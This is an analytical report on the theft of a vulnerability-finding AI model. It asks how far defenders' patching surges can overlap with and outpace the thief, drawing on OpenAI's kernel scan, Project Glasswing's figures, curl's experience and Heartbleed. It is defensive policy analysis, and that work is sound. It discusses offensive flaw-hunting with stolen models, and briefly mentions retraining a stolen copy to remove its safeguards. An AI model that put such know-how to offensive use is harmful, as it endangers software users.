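These numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold for any mix of easy and hard flaws. Two copies of one model with equal budgets can easily share less than half of their findings. The owner of a frontier model can probably outspend a thief tenfold on any software they both search, and would then find nearly every flaw the thief finds.

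The longer search also produces a longer list of flaws to fix. If the defenders can fix only 300 flaws and pick them at random, they remove 97 of the thief's flaws after 300 runs, fewer than the 130 they would remove after 30 runs, because the extra searching mostly added hard flaws that the thief had missed. But after 300 runs they also know how often each flaw turned up, about 24 times for an easy one and 3 times for a hard one. If they fix the most frequent flaws first, they remove about 144 of the thief's. Defenders should therefore record duplicates, which a patching team would normally discard. OpenAI, for instance, describes a workflow from its June 2026 patching project that rejects duplicates during triage.

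The flaws a search finds also depend on the model's instructions and its harness, the software that feeds it code, executes its commands and keeps its notes. Okta, which sells login software, ran GPT Cyber and Mythos through four pipelines on hundreds of its code repositories. Its researchers concluded that a different sequence of steps is likely to find a different type of flaw (*Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models*, 2026). According to AI Beat (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used a simpler harness on the Linux kernel, a script that went through the source one file at a time so that Claude Opus 4.6 wouldn't keep returning to the same bug.

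Carlini's precaution suggests that without it, copies of a model tend to converge on the same flaws. That would help a surge, because the defenders' copies would tend to find the flaws that the thief's copies find. But any competent searcher uses a harness that prevents this convergence, and the thief will probably spread his search across the code in some way the defenders can't see. The defenders could imitate several plausible harnesses, as Okta did for other reasons, and accept the extra duplicates.

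Access to source code mostly helps the defenders, because a vendor can give the model much more to work with than a thief can. *Teaching OpenAI 5.5 to Hunt Memory Corruption Bugs* (2026), from the security company Netskope, describes giving OpenAI's model the source code of the company's own Windows products, the means to build them, a running copy and debugger output. The model confirmed several crashes. A thief without the source has to work from the finished program, which is harder but possible. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could reverse-engineer exploits on closed-source software.

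The thief might also train the stolen copy further. Banerjee expects him to do this mainly to remove safeguards, which shouldn't much change which flaws the model notices. A state with its own collection of secret exploits could train the model on them, and the stolen copy might then learn to spot kinds of flaw that the original overlooks. It is unclear how much this would reduce the overlap between the flaws the two find. A thief in a hurry would probably skip this training, so any loss of overlap should grow with time.

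Finally, the two sides may look in different places. In October 2026, two AI companies were both searching the Linux kernel. An Anthropic employee reported a flaw that attackers could use over a network without logging in, which Hackaday traces back to version 4.4 of the kernel. OpenAI's scan that month looked for flaws that help someone who already has an account on the machine. Both searches could have been thorough and still have overlapped little. Max Justicz, an engineer who found a severe flaw in a part of Ubuntu, a Linux-based operating system, after two hours with GPT-5.6 Sol, thinks the big payoff now comes from pointing a model at code or programs that nobody has audited (quoted in Fernholz, *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*), which a thief can also do.

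### Software the defenders cannot scan

For some software, such as a payment system a bank wrote for itself or a ministry's own case database, the defenders' overlap is zero however good their model, because outside defenders don't have the code. Firmware, the software built into devices such as routers and medical pumps, has a similar problem when its maker refuses to take part in a surge or has gone out of business. A thief can still buy the device and copy its firmware, and a state may already have stolen the bank's code in an earlier break-in.

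Software that defenders can't scan limits the benefit of a surge. Suppose defenders find 96% of the thief's flaws in the software they can scan, but 30% of his flaws are in software they can't. They then find only 67% of his flaws overall. If he has 200 flaws and defenders fix 60% of the shared ones in time, he keeps about 120, compared with 85 if they could scan everything. Searching harder would help little, since even a perfect search of the accessible software would leave him with 116.

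The cap is a little looser than it looks because firmware makers reuse a lot of public code, which defenders can search. However, some flaws arise only when two public components are combined. Hackaday describes one in which OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins, could let strangers into accounts that should accept no password, but only when it ran without a common login component and with musl, a small system library that many devices and cloud images use. The developers of each project had made reasonable decisions years apart, and a defender who scanned each project separately could easily have missed the flaw. A researcher found it by building OpenSSH in every way he could think of and trying about 17,600 unusual logins on each build.

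The most direct remedy is for the owner of the code to do the scanning, as Okta and Netskope did. After a theft, someone would have to get the model to thousands of such owners, with enough help to use it. Security companies can do their own scanning. A hospital that bought its scheduling system from a contractor ten years ago probably can't, and its best option may be a mitigation such as disconnecting the system from the internet.

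### What studies of human searchers found

In 2017 two groups of researchers tried to measure how often different people find the same flaws, which the literature then called bug collision or rediscovery. Their results were very different.

For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart obtained a private group's collection of zero-day flaws covering 2002 to 2016 and checked how many of the flaws other people had later found and made public. According to CyberScoop, others had found 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years before somebody discovered it, made it public and patched it.

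That setting is fairly close to a thief's, since one party holds secret flaws and others find some of them independently. At 5.7% a year, ordinary searching by people would uncover few of the thief's flaws in the first few months. But the figure could be too low. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection was small and possibly unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public. If a second intelligence agency had found the same flaw and also kept it secret, the study would have counted the flaw as undiscovered.

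Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead used software makers' records of reported bugs, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if the records showed a duplicate report. Their first version covered more than 4,300 flaws and put rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year, according to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) soon acknowledged two mistakes. The revised paper gives 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android.

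Even the revised rates may be too high. For Chrome, the first version counted a flaw as rediscovered if its record had been merged with another or marked as a duplicate, which applied to 468 of 3,397 records. CyberSecPolitics (2017) objected that a merge doesn't show that anyone rediscovered the flaw. One team might open two records for the same mistake, or one mistake might cause two different crashes.

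The two studies disagree by so much mainly because they measured different things. The group that supplied Ablon and Bogart's data wanted flaws that would stay secret, and it may have preferred obscure ones. Herr and colleagues looked at popular products where many people hunt for the same rewards, so their data contains the flaws that most people find. They also counted a flaw as rediscovered when a second searcher reported it, while Ablon and Bogart counted it only when another searcher made it public. At the two research teams' joint talk at the Black Hat security conference, Ablon warned that the choice of time interval can also significantly change the rate. Her own figures range from under 1% to 40% depending on the interval.

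Defenders can't infer from either rate what to expect from a stolen model, because both rates describe human researchers. Researchers differ in training, habits and employers and rarely share the same blind spots, while two copies of a model share nearly all of them. The result that carries over best is Herr and colleagues' finding that more than 60% of all rediscovery of Chrome and Android flaws happened within a month of the first disclosure. If searches with a new model cluster in time the same way, the flaws most worth fixing are those the model finds in its first weeks of use.

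### OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel

One recent scan shows how much a single model can find in one large piece of software. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes an automated pipeline that looked for local privilege escalation flaws in the Linux kernel. Such a flaw lets someone with an ordinary account take complete control of the machine. The company used a cyber model it had not yet released and ran the scan in mid-October. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the count at each stage:

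| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 2,308 |
| Candidates the agents could reproduce | 1,724 |
| Working exploits that gave full control | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The agents audited about 7% of the kernel's code, covering the parts that matter for security and that ordinary users can reach. They produced the candidates in 12 hours and took 30 hours to reproduce them. The scan and manual analysis together took ten days. The whole run cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's customer prices, or just under $1,280 per flaw. Human researchers check every exploit and patch before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers.

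About a fifth of the working exploits in the run relied on a flaw that another exploit already used. An accurate count depends on carefully matching exploits to flaws. In an earlier run the agents claimed 200 successes, but reviewers found that 20 of them had reached full control through an unknown flaw other than the one the agent was supposed to be testing. Comparing two lists by the agents' own labels would have given the wrong overlap.

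The most useful evidence for a surge would be what other people found in the same period, but press accounts contradict each other about this. They agree that by the end of the ten days, kernel maintainers had fixed 61 privilege escalation flaws, had fixes waiting for 43 and were publicly discussing 299. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* counts all of these among OpenAI's own 948 flaws. Hackaday reports that they were separate from OpenAI's and that other contributors had found them.

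If TechRadar is right, up to 43% of the flaws OpenAI found were already known to somebody else within ten days, compared with under 1% after 90 days in Ablon and Bogart's data. That overlap would mean that searchers with different models and methods are converging on the same kernel flaws, and that two copies of one model would converge even more. The 43% could be too high, since some of the 299 public discussions may have started with OpenAI's own reports. If Hackaday is right, other people found about 400 flaws that OpenAI's pipeline didn't list. That would suggest that flaws are plentiful and searches overlap little, at least between different models. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing its list of 948 flaws matched against the kernel's record of fixes.

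The scan also suggests how defenders would fare if they searched with an older model. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* reports that in July GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 flaws of the same type for $513,690. The October model found almost six times as many for slightly more than twice the money. If a thief stole the October model before its release and defenders had only the July results, they would know about at most 18% of the flaws on the thief's list, and that assumes the list included every July flaw. They could spend more on the older model, but it cost about $3,100 per flaw, and the price would rise as the easy ones ran out.

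Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, has acted as if the overlap is high. In *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, The Register quotes him as saying that flaws detected with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", and he no longer wants to handle them on a private list. The volume of reports is another reason. TechSpot reports that it rose from two or three a week two years earlier to between five and ten a day in 2026, and that he called the private list "almost entirely unmanageable". He sees the reports arrive, but he hasn't published a count of duplicates.

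### Whether weaker models find the same flaws

Some researchers claim that Mythos-class models can do little that other models can't. According to Aspen Digital, the security engineer Niels Provos replicated findings from Mythos using a harness with two ordinary commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The startup Aisle has done something similar with widely available and open-source models, and claims that its results match or exceed those of Mythos in some open-source codebases.

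If this is right, defenders could find many of the flaws a thief would find before any theft, using models they already have. Everyone else could find them too, so a stolen model would give the thief less than it seems to, and a surge of patching after the theft would be somewhat less useful.

However, neither claim includes a count of shared findings. Replicating a finding is also easier than making it, because the replicator knows there is something to find and usually roughly where. A weaker model that matches some of Mythos's findings could still miss most of them. Provos's and Aisle's results show that the harness matters a great deal, as Okta's pipelines already had, but they are weak evidence about the rest of the list.

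Scores on cyber tests also don't measure whether two models find the same flaws. Aspen Digital cites tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, in which the open-weight GLM-5.2 did well against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at half the cost. But two models that each solve 60 of 100 problems may have solved the same 60 or have as few as 20 in common.

### Estimating how many flaws both searches missed

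Defenders who run the model twice can use the results to estimate how many flaws they have missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists net some, mark them and put them back, then net again and count how many of the second catch have marks.

Suppose the first run of a model finds 100 flaws, the second finds 80, and 40 flaws are in both lists. The second run caught 40 of the first run's 100 flaws, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all the flaws there are, then its 80 finds are 40% of a total of 200. In general

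total = (first run × second run) / shared = (100 × 80) / 40 = 200

The two runs together found 100 + 80 − 40 = 140 different flaws, so 60 remain unseen.

The estimate is too low if some flaws are easier to find than others. If 35 of the 40 shared flaws are so obvious that every run finds them, the first run found 65 other flaws and the second found 45, with 5 in common. The formula then gives 65 × 45 / 5 = 585 hard flaws. Adding the 35 obvious ones brings the estimated total to 620, which leaves 480 flaws unseen instead of 60.

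Obvious flaws inflate the shared count, which is the formula's denominator, so the result comes out too low. The formula is right only if a flaw that one run finds easily is no easier than average for the other run. Two copies of one model almost inevitably break that condition. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* indicated that flaws in real software, in this case Chromium and Firefox, vary in how hard they are to find.

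In this example the overlap is 40% or 50%, depending on which run's list is the denominator, but that figure combines obvious and hard flaws. Both runs found the same obvious flaws, while the second run found only 8% of the hard flaws that the first run found. A thief who keeps searching will run out of obvious flaws, so his later finds will mostly be hard ones. An overlap measured on two short runs will therefore overstate how well defenders can keep up with a thief who has months, unless they keep adding runs as well.

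The estimate will instead be too high if a harness sends the second run to files the first one skipped, because the two lists will have little in common.

Many runs give a better estimate of the number of unseen flaws than two do. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed by squaring the number seen exactly once and dividing by twice the number seen exactly twice. In the earlier example with 1,100 flaws and 300 runs, about 149 flaws would turn up once and 224 twice, so the estimate is 149² / (2 × 224), or about 50 unseen flaws. The true number is 49. The estimate is this close because all the rare flaws in the example are equally rare. If some rare flaws were much harder to find than others, the formula would give only a minimum.

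Before any theft, an AI company could measure the overlap between two searches by giving two teams the same model and software, letting each build its own harness, and comparing the flaws they find. At October's prices, a second search of the same part of the kernel would cost OpenAI about $1.2 million in computing, plus the researchers' time to check the results.

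## What happened when a restricted model was used for mass flaw-finding

Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, is the closest thing so far to a trial of a surge. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders and also ran its own search for flaws in open-source software with the model. The work was much like that of a surge, except that nobody had stolen the model and Anthropic chose the start date.

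### Who had the model and what they scanned

*Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Williams, 2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. The partners searched mainly their own code, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

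On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join the project. They included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors mostly missing from the first group. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic said it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them. In October it moved the members into one tier of a larger programme that gives security professionals its strongest models with fewer blocks.

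Getting access could be slow even for people who wanted it. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program and library for transferring data with more than twenty billion installations. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, recounts that he accepted an offer of access through the Linux Foundation and signed a contract, then waited weeks without getting access until somebody who already had the model offered to run a scan for him. He received the results on 6 May, a month after the launch. After a theft, defenders' entire head start could easily be shorter than that, so a surge would need its contracts and accounts ready beforehand.

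### From candidate to fix

Anthropic's models produce candidates, which are distinct crashes or suspected flaws. One of six outside security firms then reproduces and triages each candidate it receives, and writes a report for the maintainers if the flaw is real. Anthropic also sends some candidates straight to maintainers without this check, often because the maintainers asked for every candidate.

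Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. By then Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws, and they had fixed 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

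Some of these flaws were serious, including one in the encryption library wolfSSL that would have let an attacker forge the certificate proving that a website belongs to a particular bank. Anthropic said high and critical flaws took two weeks to fix on average. That average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unfixed, which were the great majority in May.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard for the open-source part of the project. It includes flaws of every severity, so its totals aren't comparable with the 530 and the 75. The table compares two editions of the dashboard on the same basis.

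| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. In the 23 weeks between, the models added about 640 candidates a week. The firms reviewed about 190 a week, Anthropic sent about 150 reports, and maintainers fixed about 23. At that pace, the 4,458 reports still open in November would take nearly four years to clear. The true wait is probably shorter, because some reports are false alarms, maintainers will decline to fix others, and Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes. Still, the backlog in these real projects grew, as Faghani's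 queue model predicts when discovery outpaces fixing.

Part of the delay was on Anthropic's side. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 after review. Some of the other 4,147 may have been known already or reported to maintainers without review. But Anthropic acknowledges that it and the firms haven't yet had the capacity to report many of the flaws they have confirmed. In a surge these would be the worst flaws to leave unreported, since defenders already know that they are real and that the stolen model can find them.

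For the 94.2% figure, the firms count a finding as valid whenever the bug exists, even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. They also review the findings that look most serious first. So the figure is weak evidence of how many of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates are valid, or of how many fixes a project needs.

### Reading the ledger

Schneier, who argued in 2014 for fixing nearly every flaw the government found, criticized the May update in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He complained that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, but his short post gives no comparison to support this.

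Anthropic's disclosure ledger partly addresses the complaint. For each finding it reports or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the finding's details. It publishes the details when the disclosure period ends, and anyone can then recompute the hash and check that it matches. This lets outsiders confirm what Anthropic had written down earlier, but not that the flaw is serious. The ledger covers only open-source software, so it can't be used to check the partners' results.

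The most persistent critic has been Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in the subject. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 7,349 ledger entries on 2 November, of which 217 were marked fixed and 419 withdrawn. The fixed entries are 3% of the ledger and 0.57% of all 37,966 candidates. Garrity called this a staggering failure.

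The same day's dashboard gives 629 fixes, compared with the ledger's 217. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed a similar gap in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. He suspected that AI had helped to compile the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it properly. Anthropic's glossary doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps the ledger marks a finding as fixed only around the time its details are published, which can be long after the fix. From September to November, the ledger gained only 15 fixes while the dashboard gained 208. The dashboard is probably more accurate, because Garrity has traced 442 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws, to Anthropic's work, which is hard to reconcile with only 217 fixes.

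The ledger also had about 1,650 entries marked as duplicates, up from two in September. (VulnCheck gives 1,654 in its text and 1,670 in its table.) Garrity read the jump as confirming his warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic sat on them. If he were right, this would be the best available evidence of overlap between the flaws one model finds and those everyone else finds.

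However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a bug that repeats another of Anthropic's own findings. An entry that repeats something already known to others should appear as withdrawn. But "withdrawn" also covers findings that Anthropic retracted and entries whose details it edited, so the 419 withdrawn entries don't show how many flaws others already knew about either. Duplicates rose suddenly because Anthropic found that many of the flaws it had reported were repeats and marked them as such. It then stopped counting them, which lowered its totals between October and November.

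The clean-up suggests that maintainers had received the same flaw more than once. According to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026), Anthropic had sent out nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports by October. The November figure is 3,225. Repeats probably account for most of the difference, and somebody at each project had to notice them. Defenders in a surge would want to record repeats before sending out any reports, as a guide to which flaws the thief will find. But a single search can also produce repeats, so the ledger's duplicates don't measure how well two separate searches agree.

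### Companies that fix their own code

Mozilla had the clearest success. According to Anthropic, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the increase may come from a more thorough search rather than a better model. In other open-source projects, however, fixes lagged far behind discoveries.

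Other partners have released less information. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team judged the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Microsoft expected its number of new patches to keep growing for some time, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These reports suggest that large vendors can produce more fixes within weeks. However, they are the vendors' own statements, relayed by the company whose model they used, and only Mozilla's includes both the number of flaws found and the number fixed.

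In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells to businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them over a longer period. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who go through coordinated disclosure. The 2,100 figure includes flaws of unknown severity, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked it. Still, Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, which suggests that owners' ability to change their own code mattered more than the model.

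By late May the original partners had found more than ten thousand high or critical flaws. Anthropic hasn't said how many the partners have fixed. It argued in May that releasing details would endanger users, citing the usual convention of publishing 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. That was a fair reply to Schneier in June. But by November the periods for the first findings had run out, so the argument no longer explains why Anthropic hasn't published a total for fixes, which would be of little use to an attacker.

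For open-source software, the age of the reports still explains part of the gap. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries in September to 7,349 in November, so many reports were only weeks old. Another part comes from fixes released without a public notice, which Anthropic has to search for with Claude.

### Maintainers at their limit

Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* now commits the company to agree a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. For reports made on or after 1 January 2027, the policy also cuts the target for publication from 90 days to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. Maintainers who are making progress can get 14 more days.

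The policy would work poorly after a theft. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting are exempt from the agreed pace and have a seven-day target instead. But after a theft the owner would have no evidence that the thief was using any particular flaw, so the ordinary pace would apply unless Anthropic invoked its general right to adjust deadlines. A clause covering the loss of a model would be easy to write in advance, and maintainers could then say what they would do under it.

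Overload led curl, a careful project, to stop accepting private reports of low and medium flaws from 26 October 2026. Its maintainers asked people to file these in the public issue tracker and kept only high and critical ones secret. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts, Stenberg describes key maintainers as strained almost to breaking point. He hopes outsiders will share the work, but admits that attackers get slightly longer to exploit the lesser flaws. He writes that AI was involved in every recent report to curl and that most of the reports describe genuine problems.

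He has also noticed that whenever curl announces new flaws and their fixes, researchers feed these to their own models to look for similar mistakes nearby. A thief could do the same. A surge that sends thousands of reports to tired volunteers might push more projects to handle less severe flaws in public, as curl has done, and the thief could then see those flaws before they were fixed.

Most of the money has come in a form that can't pay for people's time. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund for open-source developers and critical infrastructure, which Anthropic pays out as credits for using Claude. Maintainers can use the credits to have a model draft a fix, but not to pay a second person to read it.

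### Sending reports without a human check

By October Anthropic had concluded that its own checking was the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which sends a model's findings directly to projects that sign up. Each report explains the flaw, gives steps to reproduce it and sometimes suggests a fix. Projects can pause the reports, and unreviewed findings have no fixed publication deadline. The service is meant for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which excludes many of the projects that would be a concern in a surge.

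In a trial described in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), professional testers assessed 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. They judged 85 good enough for Anthropic's normal disclosure process. Another 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption library much of the internet uses, said the raw reports were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". WolfSSL received 74 reports, of which two were false and five were added to the CVE list, according to the Russian article *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026).

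Curl got a different result. On 5 November the scanner's first email to the project listed 45 vulnerabilities, all but one of which the model had rated low. Stenberg gives the verdicts that curl's maintainers reached:

| Curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The tests measured different things. The 97 findings were ones the model considered serious, and testers working for Anthropic judged them. Curl's 45 were almost all minor, and the maintainers judged them by a stricter standard for "low" than they had used before. VulnCheck cites curl's rejections as a reason to doubt the 94.2%, but that rate covers only findings that the outside firms had reviewed, and nobody had reviewed curl's 45 before the maintainers did. The curl result does show how much sorting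 is left to do when people don't check the findings first. The model found real defects in 41 of 45 cases but was wrong about the security of 36 of them.

Models also exaggerate severity elsewhere. Among findings in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, by Garrity's count. A surge with limited fixing capacity has to choose what to fix first, and inflated ratings would waste some of that capacity. The maintainers' ratings have a weakness too, because a team that fixes only the top-rated flaws may leave minor ones that together allow a break-in. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Rocky Giglio, who runs a cloud security firm, on attackers using AI to chain flaws together. While preparing OSS Scanner, Anthropic found several flaws that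 it could chain this way, in the worst case to take over a machine without logging in.

### What the scans found in curl

Curl is a hard test because many tools had already checked its code. In the 8 to 10 months before Mythos, AI tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. The Mythos scan in May covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, the curl team judged that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty other bugs, with almost no false alarms.

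Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had. He cautioned that this was only one project and that the first tools had easier bugs to find. Defenders who had already searched their software with weaker models would probably see similar results in a surge, with fewer flaws left for the stolen model to find. Most projects haven't done this, and Stenberg expects any project that has never used AI tools to find a huge number of flaws once it starts.

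That autumn, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find one of the worst curl flaws in a long time. A malicious server can break off an upload from curl in a way that leaves curl using memory it has already released. By filling that memory with its own data, the server might run code on the machine that sent the file. Curl's maintainers think an attack would be extremely difficult in practice and rated the flaw's severity high instead of critical.

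The May report had stated that curl contained no memory-safety flaws, the class this one belongs to, and had listed the relevant part of the code among the areas covered. Either a programmer introduced the flaw after May or the first scan missed it. A thief has months to search again, and if the scan missed the flaw, a clean result from a strong model is weak evidence that another search would find nothing, even in code as well tested as curl's.

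### Fixes written by models

Patching would keep up better with flaw-finding if models could write the fixes too. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this, but doesn't say how many of the patches pass review. OpenAI has a comparable tool, Codex Security, originally named Aardvark. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, it reads a whole codebase, tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment, and attaches a patch for a person to review before accepting it. Both companies leave the final decision to a human, as OpenAI also did in its October scan of the Linux kernel.

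Curl's experience is the best public evidence on the quality of the reports and patches. A few of the patches that came with the 45 reports were almost exactly what the project needed. More often, a maintainer had to read an overlong report, work out the problem and write the fix. The one completely wrong report had the issue backwards, so its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described. When Stenberg wrote up the results, eleven of the reported bugs were still open.

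Anthropic caps its liability to users of OSS Scanner at $1,000 and warns that a suggested patch may break code. A bad patch harms the project that accepts it and everyone who installs it. Volunteers under pressure in a surge would be tempted to accept patches they hadn't fully understood, so spare engineers could usefully review model-written fixes for projects that can't review them. Companies can take more risk with their own software because they have test machines and can reverse a bad update.

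### No thief to compare with

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic, and Garrity took this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. Fixes may instead have arrived before attackers could exploit the flaws, as the project intended. Attackers may also be exploiting other flaws on the list undetected, since VulnCheck can count only detected attacks. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing what an attacker with a similar model had found.

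Glasswing can't measure how many of the same flaws a thief would find, for the same reason, but it offers a few hints about overlap with other searchers. By September, maintainers had fixed 18 of the findings whose details were public before Anthropic reported them. In one case VulnCheck describes, AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic's report. Stenberg thinks that if curl hadn't asked for its 45 reports, someone else would probably have found the same problems and sent them in. These examples all involve different tools, though, and the overlap between two copies of one model would have to be higher to justify a surge.

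The maintainers also didn't know of any emergency. They fitted the reports into their ordinary work, and some asked for fewer. Maintainers who learned that a hostile state had the same model might drop everything else for a few weeks, and 23 fixes a week would then be far too low an estimate for a surge. Curl's maintainers, though, were already near their limit and might not have been able to do much more. Telling hundreds of volunteer projects would also make the theft public, and the thief might then attack sooner.

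Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as fixed when the maintainer releases a patch, and doesn't track the last step, which is installing it.

### Removing code instead of fixing it

Defenders can sometimes protect a program without finding the flaws the thief could use. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to search for code that strangers could reach but didn't need to. Claude searched 25 large open-source projects, with more than five million lines of code and over 17,000 configuration options. It found nearly 500 problems, including security settings that cancelled each other out.

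In OpenSSH, people who hadn't logged in could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a type of digital signature, even though the feature was off by default. OpenSSH's developers blocked this access in version 10.6, along with access to other code, and about 20% of the program is now out of reach before login. Attackers who haven't logged in can't use any flaws in that part, including undiscovered ones.

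This kind of change works even if defenders and the thief find different flaws, as they might if the thief searches differently or has trained his copy on secret exploits. It can't replace ordinary fixes, because most programs have to accept some input from strangers. A maintainer also still has to check that no user needs the code. But one such change can remove many flaws at once, so if maintainers' time is the main shortage during a surge, defenders should probably look for these changes first.

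## Heartbleed and Log4Shell: two mass-patching efforts measured

Glasswing's figures end when a maintainer releases a fix. The best measurements of what happens next come from two older emergencies, Heartbleed in April 2014 and Log4Shell in December 2021. In each case, one flaw in free software exposed a large part of the internet, and administrators around the world dropped other work to deal with it. Few flaws have had so much attention, so these responses probably show about the best that a patching surge could achieve for any single flaw.

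### How Heartbleed leaked memory

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, the encryption library. Two computers with an encrypted connection can check that they are still connected by exchanging heartbeats. One sends a short message along with its length, and the other sends the message back.

OpenSSL didn't check the stated length of a heartbeat. If an attacker sent a few bytes and claimed to have sent 64 kilobytes, the server returned those bytes followed by whatever was next to them in memory. That could include passwords, private messages or the server's private key, the secret number a website uses to prove its identity. The fix was a check that discards any heartbeat whose stated length is longer than the message.

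Ordinary websites didn't need heartbeats, which are useful mainly for a less common type of encrypted connection. But administrators couldn't switch the feature off in a settings file. To remove it, they had to rebuild OpenSSL, which was probably more work than installing the fix.

### Who knew before publication

*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) reconstructs the order in which people learned of the flaw. Neel Mehta of Google found it on 21 March, and Google patched its own servers the same day. Google told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. The security firm Codenomicon found the flaw independently on 2 April and reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre. The two discoveries were twelve days apart, not two as Schneier wrote, but twelve days is still close for a flaw that had been in released software for two years.

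OpenSSL's developers decided to disclose the flaw once they learned that two groups knew of it, and they released the fix on 7 April. Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook already knew about the flaw. Red Hat, Debian and a few other makers of operating systems had less than a day's notice, while Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had none. Durumeric and colleagues think this hasty and uneven disclosure delayed patching, because users of some systems had to wait for their vendor to release a patch.

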